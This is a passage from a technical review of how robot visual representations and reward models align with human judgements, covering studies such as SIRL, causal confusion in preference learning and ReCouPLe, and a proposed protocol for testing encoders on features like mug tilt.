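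$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i),$$

which points towards the kinds of state that earn reward. Its policy takes *z* as an input and immediately pursues the task.

During training, the policy maximises

$$F(s,a,z)^{\top} z + \alpha\, Q(s,a,z).$$

The first term estimates future reward for the task that *z* describes. The second favours movements that another network can't distinguish from human ones. The team took the human movements from 29 hours of motion capture of people walking, dancing and doing other everyday things, with no labels for what was good or bad.

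Fifty people then watched clips of the two controllers on 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses, and judged whether each controller had done the task and which one moved more naturally.

| | TD3, trained per task | General controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 249.7 | 151.7 |
| Target poses reached, measured automatically | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more human-like, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
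| Judged more human-like, target poses | 6% | 69% |

On the reward tasks, the evaluators judged that both controllers succeeded about equally often, even though TD3 earned a far higher reward. Much of the extra reward therefore came from behaviour they didn't count as doing the task better. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to underspecified rewards. For instance, a normal walk and a flailing run may earn the same reward for moving forward. On the target poses, TD3's lead over the general controller was also smaller in people's ratings of success than on the automatic measure.

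Only the general controller was trained with the human recordings, so the second term in its objective is the most likely source of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that unsupervised learning makes robots move like people. To separate the effect of the recordings from that of unsupervised learning, evaluators would have to compare the general controller with a version trained without the recordings, or with TD3 trained to imitate them. The evaluators also judged naturalness rather than preference, and someone might prefer a stiff robot that never drops a plate to a graceful one that occasionally does.

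The experiment also tested behaviour more than vision. The controller received the body's exact pose and speed, with no camera images and no objects to handle. The experiment shows that reward and human judgement can rank two controllers in opposite orders, but we can't use it to judge which encoder would better represent spilled coffee.

### Does agreement come with capability?

One view is that an encoder agrees more with people as it becomes more capable. People and robots deal with the same objects and physics, so an encoder that supports more tasks should keep more of the distinctions people use. The scene-record results fit this view, as do the high scores of the image models that agreed most with people. The gains from tuning on similarity judgements also suggest that agreement and capability share causes, but they show only that increasing agreement can improve capability, not that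 increasing capability improves agreement.

Others hold that researchers have to seek agreement with people separately from performance. In a 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which supports this view, neither a model's size nor its accuracy did much to predict its agreement with people. The BEiT models show that a network can learn new categories well without agreeing much with people. In robotics, the humanoid ratings also support this view, as does the finding that representations lost object positions when trained for success.

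These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different properties. The scene-record study tested what information encoders encode, the similarity studies tested how they weight that information, and the humanoid ratings were of a controller's behaviour. Greater capability could well lead encoders to encode more physical state without leading them to weight it as people do or making robots behave carefully. The real disagreement is over how many of the features people care about will start to affect success as robots take on harder tasks. For example, a robot can hardly succeed at carrying soup upstairs without controlling tilt, but it could put away all the pans in a kitchen while making a lot of noise.

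No robot study seems to have tested this directly by training the same policy on many encoders, measuring its success with each and having people rate the resulting behaviour. The closest evidence comes from two studies of R3M. Hu and colleagues found it best for copying demonstrations but poor as a source of distance rewards. In the real-arm study by Tian and colleagues described earlier, rankings based on R3M's distances led to behaviour that the user liked less than the original policy's on two of three tasks. So success and human approval are both low when R3M's distances define what is good. It is unknown whether people would like the behaviour of policies that use R3M only as input, where it succeeds most.

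## How much human input closes the gap?

When a self-supervised representation misses or underweights a distinction people care about, human input can correct it. Experiments have used anywhere from five typed corrections to more than 50,000 simulated comparisons, and more input did not reliably work better. RAPL needed only 150 rankings in simulation, and labeling 2.5% of the actions greatly improved a latent-action model. How much input a robot needs seems to depend largely on how clearly each answer identifies the feature the person has in mind.

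### Asking which two movements are alike

Most methods ask people which behaviour they prefer and rely on a good representation emerging from the answers. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues teach the representation first, using triplet queries that ask people which two of three robot arm movements are most alike. Suppose two movements keep a mug upright but take different routes, while a third follows the first route with the mug tipped. Someone who cares about tilt picks the first two, although the first and third have more similar coordinates.

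Training uses a triplet loss,

$$L(A,P,N) = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

where *A* and *P* are the two movements the person picked, *N* is the third, *d* is squared distance in the representation and α is a safety margin. The method adds up two such losses, one with each of the picked movements as *A*.

Suppose the encoder gives each movement one number for its route and one for its tilt, and the three movements are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance is 4 between the first and second, 1 between the first and third, and 5 between the second and third. With α = 1, the loss is max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) + max(4 − 5 + 1, 0) = 4. If training halves the route number and doubles the tilt number, the squared distances become 1, 4 and 5, and the loss falls to zero.

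The person's answer doesn't include whether a tipped mug is good or bad. People with opposite preferences can therefore use the same representation, and each then teaches the robot a reward based on it.

Bobu and colleagues measured how accurately a linear probe could recover the true features from the frozen representation. They also trained a reward network built on the representation to learn 20 new preferences, each from 10 to 190 comparisons, and measured how well it predicted the simulated person's choices between movements that were not in its training data.

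They tested this in two simulations. In the small one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid, and 19 numbers describe its path and the final angle of its cup. The simulated person cares about that angle and the distances to a laptop and two obstacles. The large one is the arm simulation described earlier, with 2,037 numbers and four features. SIRL and the encoders pretrained on preferences received the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000. The comparison also included a self-supervised autoencoder and a random, untrained encoder.

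With 1,000 answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both simulations. In the arm simulation, 100 answers were too few to give it an advantage. In the small simulation, the autoencoder predicted preferences about as well as the other alternatives and was a useful starting point for SIRL. In the larger arm simulation, it did much worse, and starting from it made SIRL worse too. Bobu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction works poorly when the input has many correlated numbers.

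The random encoder often beat encoders pretrained on preferences. Pretraining can teach spurious features, and an encoder with a wrong bias can be harder to correct than one with no bias. Spreading the answers over more people didn't reliably help. With 50 simulated people, even 1,000 answers come to only 20 per person, and in the small simulation the resulting encoder recovered the features less well than the random one.

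### Ten people and two features

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people from their campus, most with a technical background. The arm simulation now had only two relevant features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, and the team trained one shared representation on all 1,000 answers. Each person also compared 100 pairs of movements according to an assigned preference, such as staying high above the table because of smoke.

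The probe's error was about half as large with SIRL as with a random encoder. SIRL also predicted people's choices better (p = 0.025), though the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. An encoder trained on the other nine people's similarity answers did almost as well for the tenth person (p = 0.043). A group could therefore share the work of teaching the features, and a newcomer would only have to teach their own preference.

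Some users found the flat view of the scene misleading, and others struggled to decide which movements were alike when both features changed. A more basic problem is that the researchers had explained the two features beforehand, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" what users attended to. Although people could pass on features they had been told to consider, the study doesn't show which ones they would have considered unprompted. It also had no self-supervised encoder for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the users' answers would add to such an encoder.

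### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Preference-trained encoders can do worse than random ones because a comparison shows which behaviour a person prefers but not why. The learner may attribute the preference to something that merely accompanied the real reason, a mistake known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three tasks. The reward functions predicted new comparisons well, but robots trained on them often failed.

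| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward mostly tracked the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's instead of the distance between them. Let *x* be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres, with negative values behind it. When the spoon moves from 30 to 10, the correct reward −|*x*| and the mistaken reward −*x* both rise from −30 to −10. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 but the mistaken one is +20. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the face, so the comparisons could hardly distinguish the two formulas, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards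 the back of the person's head.

The data were also probably less varied than the number of comparisons implies. There are exactly 52,326 ways to pair 324 recordings, which suggests that all the comparisons for a task came from about 324 movements. Comparing the same recordings in more combinations can't show the learner what lies behind the head.

In the itch-scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger reward network produced a robot that could scratch. The input contained enough information to work out whether the robot had scratched the right place, but the network had to combine contact, movement and force to do so. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one feature, "scratched".

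They also tested what happens when the reward model can't observe something the person cares about. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to 97% success, but removing information about the food reduced this to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so the missing information harmed reward learning, not the robot's ability to feed. A frozen encoder that discards information about coffee could cause the same problem. People's objections to spills would still influence the reward, but the learner would have to attribute them to some other feature.

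### Adding the reason

People can remove some of this ambiguity by explaining their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers that the robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The comparisons fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red ones equally well. The reason "because the box is larger" shows that the person cares about size rather than color.

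Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ in the representation. It then splits the representation φ of each movement into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training requires the first part to explain the preference. One version also penalizes any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. Suppose the reward adds a number for size to a number for colour, so the large red box scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the small blue one scores 0. If the colours are swapped, both boxes score 1. The penalty pushes the encoder to remove colour's contribution. Without that contribution, the large box scores 1 and the small one 0, whatever their colours.

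The simulated tests used cubes whose size and colour always went together within a task. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, a reward model trained on comparisons from a picking task and a placing task ranked 60% of the picking pairs correctly. Adding reasons to the comparisons raised accuracy to 82%, and in a test with camera images it raised accuracy from 17% to 71%. But with four tasks, adding reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%.

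The method with reasons still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons included them. Increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped the plain method only slightly, while the method with reasons reached 91%. But a program wrote these reasons, and in the cube tasks it always named the correct feature. People may give vague reasons, or mention the laptop when the arm's speed bothered them.

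### Teaching features directly

If the missing feature is known, someone can teach it by itself, as in the work by Bobu and colleagues discussed earlier. The "scratched" feature shows how much adding one well-chosen feature can help. But Bobu and colleagues point out in *SIRL* that people may not be able to break their judgement down into separate features they can teach.

Another option is to reuse existing human labels. Huo and colleagues did this in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, with 41,000 labelled clips from Ego4D. The encoders had to recognise whether an object changes state, find when the change begins, and locate the hands and objects involved. These skills could help with spills, because coffee leaving a mug is a change of state.

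Average success in three simulated benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the encoder and benchmark, but success on some tasks fell. With R3M, for example, success at opening one kind of cabinet door fell from 38% to 29%. In a separate comparison on that task, training on the two time-related skills helped, while training on locating hands and objects hurt. Labels that people chose for good reasons can therefore still make a representation less useful for a particular task. The robot's user doesn't have to provide anything new, but also has no say in which features the encoder is taught.

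### Correcting the robot in words

The easiest way for people to name a missing feature is to describe it in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a short program computes each feature on the robot's list. When a user objects to coffee near the laptop, a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover other electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. Demonstrations then determine the weight of each remaining feature.

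In seven simulated tests, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In longer simulated sequences, the robot usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections.

Twelve people then typed five corrections for each of three tasks. They rated the method higher than the add-only method for task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unintended consequences. As in the SIRL study, the researchers chose the preferences, and they also showed participants the desired movement.

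A sentence can do this much because the language model can already classify phones and laptops as electronics, and the robot can measure its distance to either. If a frozen encoder had discarded the phone, the same sentence would describe a feature that no program could compute from the representation. The method also ignores any part of a correction about how heavily to weight a feature, such as a request to stay "even further" from the laptop.

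### Several judgements about the same pair

Sometimes a person can't give a useful overall preference because each behaviour is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot moves toast to a plate. One attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People compare the attempts separately on criteria such as hygiene, speed and quality of plating, instead of choosing between them overall.

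A reward model learns a score for each named criterion, and the team trains the vision-language-action model π0.5 to act according to those scores. The table compares this policy with one trained on overall preferences. The second policy used about as many labels on most tasks, and therefore many more pairs of videos. Each success rate comes from 20 trials on a real arm.

| Task | Pairs judged by criterion | Success with separate criteria | Success with overall preferences |
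|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 70% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% |

Policies trained on separate criteria succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the best alternative, which imitated successful attempts. Collecting nearly five times as many overall preferences raised the average success rate of policies trained on them only from 33% to 34%. The cube task exaggerates the difference, because a policy trained on one overall score can't be told which bowl to use. Without that task, the additional overall preferences raised success from 30% to 39%, compared with 73% for separate criteria.

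Labelling was also about 1.85 times faster per label, according to Torne and colleagues, since one viewing of two videos produced several labels. In the toast task, people gave about five labels per pair, so judging a pair would have taken roughly 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. People described their criteria in 41 different ways, which fell into six topics. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three tasks, so most of the evidence shows the value of judging criteria separately, not of letting people choose them.

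### Comparisons without new human judges

Reward models can also learn from comparisons that nobody makes by hand. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained an image-and-text model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. A program built the comparisons, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. People contributed demonstrations, instructions and some success labels, but did not rank the pairs.

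The team tested whether the model ranked failed, imperfect and successful attempts in the right order, using recordings from three institutions. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.31 with training on progress alone. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. In one example, the predicted progress fell sharply when the robot dropped a marker, a kind of mistake that progress rewards often miss.

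Training with the reward also raised a robot's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while training with a rival reward model reached 55%. But the programs that built the comparisons ranked success above failure, so the comparisons contain little information about whether a successful delivery was careful. Robometer also can't detect contact forces, may miss rare failures, and wasn't trained to predict safety-critical states.

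These methods address different parts of the gap between robots and people:

| Human input | Can it add a missing feature? | Does it determine what is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity queries | Yes, if the encoder's input contains it | No |
| Labels for one feature | Yes, with the same condition | No |
| Labelled perceptual skills | Only features those skills need | No |
| Spoken or typed corrections | Only if the robot can already measure it | Partly; demonstrations set the weights |
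| Comparisons by criterion | Yes, if the videos show it | Yes, for each criterion |
| Automatically built comparisons | Yes, if it separates success from failure | Only by the chosen definition of success |

Which input is enough therefore depends on whether the encoder has dropped the feature or only given it too little weight.

### Will larger models make this unnecessary?

A large enough model might learn what people usually mind from text and video, and other AI models could supply any remaining labels. Some evidence supports this. Robometer improved without new human rankings, and the language model in the editing study could infer from one sentence about a laptop that the user would want to protect a phone.

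AI-generated labels can be unreliable. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons contradicted each other in 20% of cases. The comparisons matched human experts' rankings better, so the team adjusted the scores to agree with the comparisons. This removed the contradictions from the training data, but a score and a comparison that agree can both be wrong about what a person would prefer.

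More data of the same kind also doesn't resolve an ambiguity. If the preferred box is always both large and red, even a million comparisons can't show whether people care about size or color. Resolving the ambiguity takes different data, such as a large blue box or, in Robometer's case, failed attempts. Larger collections may well include such cases for common mistakes like dropping things, but they are less likely to for something few people record, like putting a pan down quietly next to a sleeping cat.

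Some preferences can't be learned in advance. One person may want a mug far from the laptop and another may want it close, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong for one of them, however much data it has seen. The editing study found that its language model handled widely shared preferences easily but failed on personal or counterintuitive ones. Scale could therefore remove most of the work of teaching shared features, but each person would still have to explain their current preferences.

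Closing the gap might take very little human input. SIRL used 1,000 queries and Tien and colleagues used 52,326 comparisons, but both trained small networks that started with almost no knowledge of the world. RAPL started from a pretrained image encoder and used far fewer queries.

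## How should a new representation be tested?

A test of a new representation has to distinguish a dropped feature from an underweighted one, because they need different remedies. Suppose a research team wants to use a new video encoder in the mug-carrying robot. The team needs recordings of the robot, people to judge them, and a simulator in which the team can change one thing at a time.

### Asking people what went wrong

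The team begins with a few dozen recordings of robots carrying mugs, most of them successful deliveries, and shows them to people two at a time. Each person picks the one they would rather have had in their kitchen and writes down why. The team doesn't mention tilt, laptops or any other feature, to avoid a weakness of the SIRL study, whose participants had heard about both relevant features beforehand.

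Evaluators' written reasons can reveal preferences that their scores don't show. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators regularly gave two robot attempts the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more quickly or confidently. Asking for reasons can also improve people's judgements. In *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged robot videos more accurately when they had to justify their choice in writing.

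Thirty people are probably enough. If one person in ten would mention a feature, the chance that none of 30 does is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This assumes that the recordings show the feature going wrong. If no recording has a sleeping cat in it, for example, nobody will mention one. Two researchers then separately sort the reasons into features and compare their lists. They might count both "nearly spilled it" and "held it crooked" as tilt.

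The team should repeat this step as the robot improves. People watching a robot that drops half its mugs will mostly complain about the drops. Similarly, when Torne and colleagues trained a robot to fold shorts, people at first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment.

### Building pairs that differ in one feature

Suppose people mostly mention tilt, speed, height and distance to the laptop. For each feature, the team makes matched pairs of recordings that have the same start, outcome and duration and differ only in that feature. In a tilt pair, both mugs arrive upright in the same place, but one leans 25 degrees for two seconds on the way. The mug should lean inside the gripper while the arm moves the same way in both recordings. If the whole wrist turned, the robot's joint angles could reveal the tilt, and the test wouldn't show whether the encoder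 had captured it from the image.

The recordings being compared have to have the same outcome, because a difference between success and failure can hide other differences. *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic evaluators with people's ratings of 800 simulated recordings. Three existing evaluators had average rank correlations with the ratings of 0.45 to 0.68 across all recordings, but only 0.06 to 0.22 among successful ones. The team's own scorer, which deducts points for specific faults such as putting an object down in the wrong place, still reached 0.59 among successful recordings.

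Tests should also control for video length. Liang and colleagues gave their reward model, Robometer, exactly eight frames of every video so that it couldn't use length as a sign of quality.

The team also needs control pairs that look different but people judge equally good, such as the same delivery on a white and on a red tablecloth. Another pair might be an empty mug carried upright and the same mug carried tilted. People have to confirm that these differences don't matter to them, since the researchers could be wrong.

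Triplets that combine a matched pair with a control pair are especially informative:

- A: upright mug, white tablecloth
- B: leaning mug, white tablecloth
- C: upright mug, red tablecloth

Someone who cares about tilt will say that A and C are most alike, while an encoder dominated by colour will put A closest to B. The question should mention the task, such as "In which two did the robot carry the coffee most similarly?", because people may otherwise go by colour too. Other triplets should set two relevant features against each other, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop, to measure their relative weight. Triplets are less useful when one option changes a single feature and the other changes that feature plus another, as the earlier four-mug example showed.

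### How far people agree

No encoder can match everyone if people disagree. To measure this disagreement, the team has ten people answer the same 100 triplets and computes how often each person gives the most common answer of the other nine. The average is the human ceiling. The team should score the encoder against the same groups of nine, so that the encoder and the people are judged against the same answers.

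Since guessing scores 33.3%, an encoder that scores 60% when the ceiling is 80% has covered

$$\frac{60 - 33.3}{80 - 33.3} = 0.57,$$

or 57% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. An encoder that has learned typical answers could even exceed the ceiling.

The ceiling for matched pairs may be well below the published figures for robot videos. In *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator agreed with the first on 95.4% of 1,000 recordings, but they only had to decide whether the robot had succeeded. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored recordings of real robots from 1 to 10, and each expert's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the others'. More than a third of those recordings were failures, which are easy to rank below successes. Experts probably agree less about which of two successful deliveries was better.

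The number of people needed depends on the judgement. For the recordings that Xue and colleagues used, single raters had a correlation of 0.82, and adding a ninth rater would have raised reliability by only 0.003. Judgements of how safe a street looks to pedestrians are much noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.37 with a single rating per image, 0.78 with the average of ten and 0.87 with the average of twenty. A small pilot will show which of these two cases judgements about the mug are closer to.

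Short clips help annotators agree. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators looked for failures in videos generated by robot world models. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds.

Training the raters also helps. In *RoboJudge* (2026), four rounds of practice and feedback raised exact agreement on a five-point scale from 32.8% to 52.9%. But those annotators were learning to apply the researchers' checklist. For the mug, the team wants to know what people notice without a checklist, so it should let raters practise with the software but not correct their answers.

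### Testing whether tilt is encoded, weighted and used

To test whether tilt is encoded, the team freezes the encoder and trains a linear probe to predict the tilt recorded by the simulator. All recordings from one kitchen go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe can't score well by recognising a kitchen. On new matched pairs, the team counts how often the probe gives the leaning mug the higher reading, which would happen half the time by chance. Lighting and the stage of the task are the same within a pair, so they can't explain a good result. The team can also train the probe on shuffled labels to measure how much it memorises. For rare hazards, the mutual-information score is more informative than accuracy.

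If the probe fails, the team shows people the robot's own camera images and asks which mug is leaning. If people can't tell either, the camera is probably the problem. If they can, the encoder has probably dropped the tilt or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Testing the weights requires no training. The team computes the distances between the recordings in each triplet and counts how often the closest two are the ones most people chose. The team should compute distance exactly as the robot will. The V-JEPA 2 planner, for example, compares representations position by position across the image, so averaging over the positions first would test different distances.

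The test of use begins with real images. The team gives the policy an image of the upright mug and the matching image of the leaning one, and compares the actions. If they are the same, the policy doesn't respond to tilt in that scene. If they differ, the team tries to produce the same change from inside. It computes δ, the average difference between the representations of leaning and upright mugs in other pairs, and adds it to the representation of this upright mug. If π(*z*) is the policy's action for representation *z*, a suitable score is

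$$1 - \frac{\lVert \pi(z_{\text{upright}} + \delta) - \pi(z_{\text{leaning}}) \rVert}{\lVert \pi(z_{\text{upright}}) - \pi(z_{\text{leaning}}) \rVert}.$$

Suppose the robot turns its wrist 10 degrees to correct the leaning mug, doesn't turn it for the upright one, and turns it 7 degrees after the shift. The score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A shift of the same size in a random direction should score close to zero.

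As with the failed attempt to steer task progress, the policy may still use the feature even if the score is low. A distance-based planner has no policy to test, but the team can add δ to the representation of the goal and see whether the planner tips the mug.

### Three encoders for comparison

A new encoder should at least outscore an untrained encoder with the same architecture. Some trained encoders in the simulations by Bobu and colleagues failed to do so. If the new encoder beats chance but not its untrained copy, the training hasn't helped with this feature.

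The true simulator state is a useful comparison at the other end. It consists of the exact tilt, speed, height and distance to the laptop, so it encodes every feature on the list. Its distances may still not match people's judgments, for example because the features are weighted badly. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu and colleagues combined measurements such as smoothness, collisions and time into one score. The score's rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.78 with weights set by hand and 0.90 with weights fitted to experts' rankings, which is about as high as the agreement between the experts themselves. If the simulator state does badly on the triplets even with fitted weights, the list of features is probably incomplete.

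The team should use the simulator's measurements but not its rule for deciding whether the task succeeded. *PROVE* describes 8,677 recordings on which the simulator's success rule and an automatic judge disagreed. People who saw neither result agreed with the automatic judge on 95% of these recordings.

The third comparison is a copy of the new encoder with a last layer trained on people's answers to other triplets. If this copy does much better than the original, the encoder had the information but weighted it differently from people. If it does no better, the encoder may lack the information, or the team may have collected too few answers.

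### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the encoder agrees with people on 75% of 200 independent triplets. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06,$$

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%. That is enough to rule out guessing but not to choose between two good encoders. If one encoder's true agreement is 75% and another's is 70%, and each gets its own triplets, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

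$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

triplets per encoder, or 2,500 in total.

Giving both encoders the same triplets saves most of this work. Triplets that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so what matters is *D*, the share on which exactly one is right:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2}.$$

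If the encoders' mistakes are unrelated, *D* is 0.40 and the team needs about 1,250 triplets in total, half as many as before. But encoders usually get many of the same triplets wrong, which lowers *D*. For example, if the better encoder alone is right on 10% of triplets and the other alone is right on 5%, *D* is 0.15 and about 460 triplets are enough.

These figures are correct only if the triplets are independent, and triplets from the same kitchen usually aren't. With ten triplets per kitchen and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the team needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many triplets, or about 670. The confidence intervals also have to account for this correlation. *Ego2Act* (2026), which evaluates generated videos of people handling objects, does so by resampling whole cases instead of single videos. Asking five people about the same triplet makes its answer more reliable,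 but the triplet still counts only once towards the sample size.

With four features, 670 triplets per feature and five people per triplet, the team would collect 13,400 answers. At 20 seconds per answer, that is about 75 hours of people's time. The team can reuse these answers to test every later encoder, as long as nobody trains on them.

### From results to remedies

The table shows what each pattern of results suggests for a feature such as tilt.

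| Can people see it in the robot's images? | Encoded | Weighted | Used | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | The camera doesn't record it | Add a sensor |
| Yes | No | No | No | The encoder dropped it | Train the encoder with a loss for this feature, or replace it |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The feature is there, but not in linear form | Try a small nonlinear probe |
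| Yes | Yes | No | No | Other features drown it out | Adjust the distances with human rankings, then retrain the policy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The policy has learned to pick it out | Keep the policy, but don't use distance as a reward |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The policy ignores it | Add demonstrations in which the right action depends on it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The representation passes for this feature | Have people rate the robot's behaviour |

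Even a robot in the last row could respond to a leaning mug in a way people dislike, such as by jerking it upright.

Results will vary by degree, so the team should decide what counts as "yes" before seeing them. One workable rule for the weights is that the encoder must clearly outperform an untrained copy of itself and score at least halfway between chance and the human ceiling. The halfway threshold is arbitrary, and a team whose robot carries boiling soup would want a higher one.

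If the ceiling is close to chance, people may want different things, and the team should compare the encoder with each person separately. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personal preferences in robot manipulation, includes 37 preferences that 15 people rated for plausibility in a household.

### Existing human judgements of robot behaviour

Several recent collections could save the team some work. The table lists what people judged in each one and what the mug test would still need.

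| Collection | Human judgements | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena (Atreya and colleagues) | 612 comparisons on real arms, with written reasons | Several people judging the same pair |
| RobotArena ∞ (Jangir and colleagues) | 8,749 comparisons of simulated attempts, with written reasons | Pairs that differ in only one feature |
| Eval-Actions (Liu and colleagues) | More than 6,000 recordings of real robots, each scored by ten experts | Criteria chosen by the people judging |
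| BOT-Events (Xue and colleagues) | 800 simulated recordings, each scored by eight people | Real robots, and faults named by the people judging |
| LIBERO-PeRM (*LIBERO-PeRM*) | Ratings of 37 preferences and their demonstrations by 15 people | Comparisons between behaviours |

Older collections are smaller. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses sets of 100 or 500 pairs of simulated movements, which experts compared using criteria they were given. Robometer's public collection is far larger, but its comparisons include no new human judgements.

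None of these collections includes people's judgements of which behaviours are most alike, so they can't supply the triplets. Matched pairs are also hard to extract, because two policies attempting the same task usually differ in many ways. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it difficult to vary a single condition. The written reasons in RoboArena and RobotArena ∞ are more immediately useful, because a team could draw its first list of features from them before making any recordings of its own.
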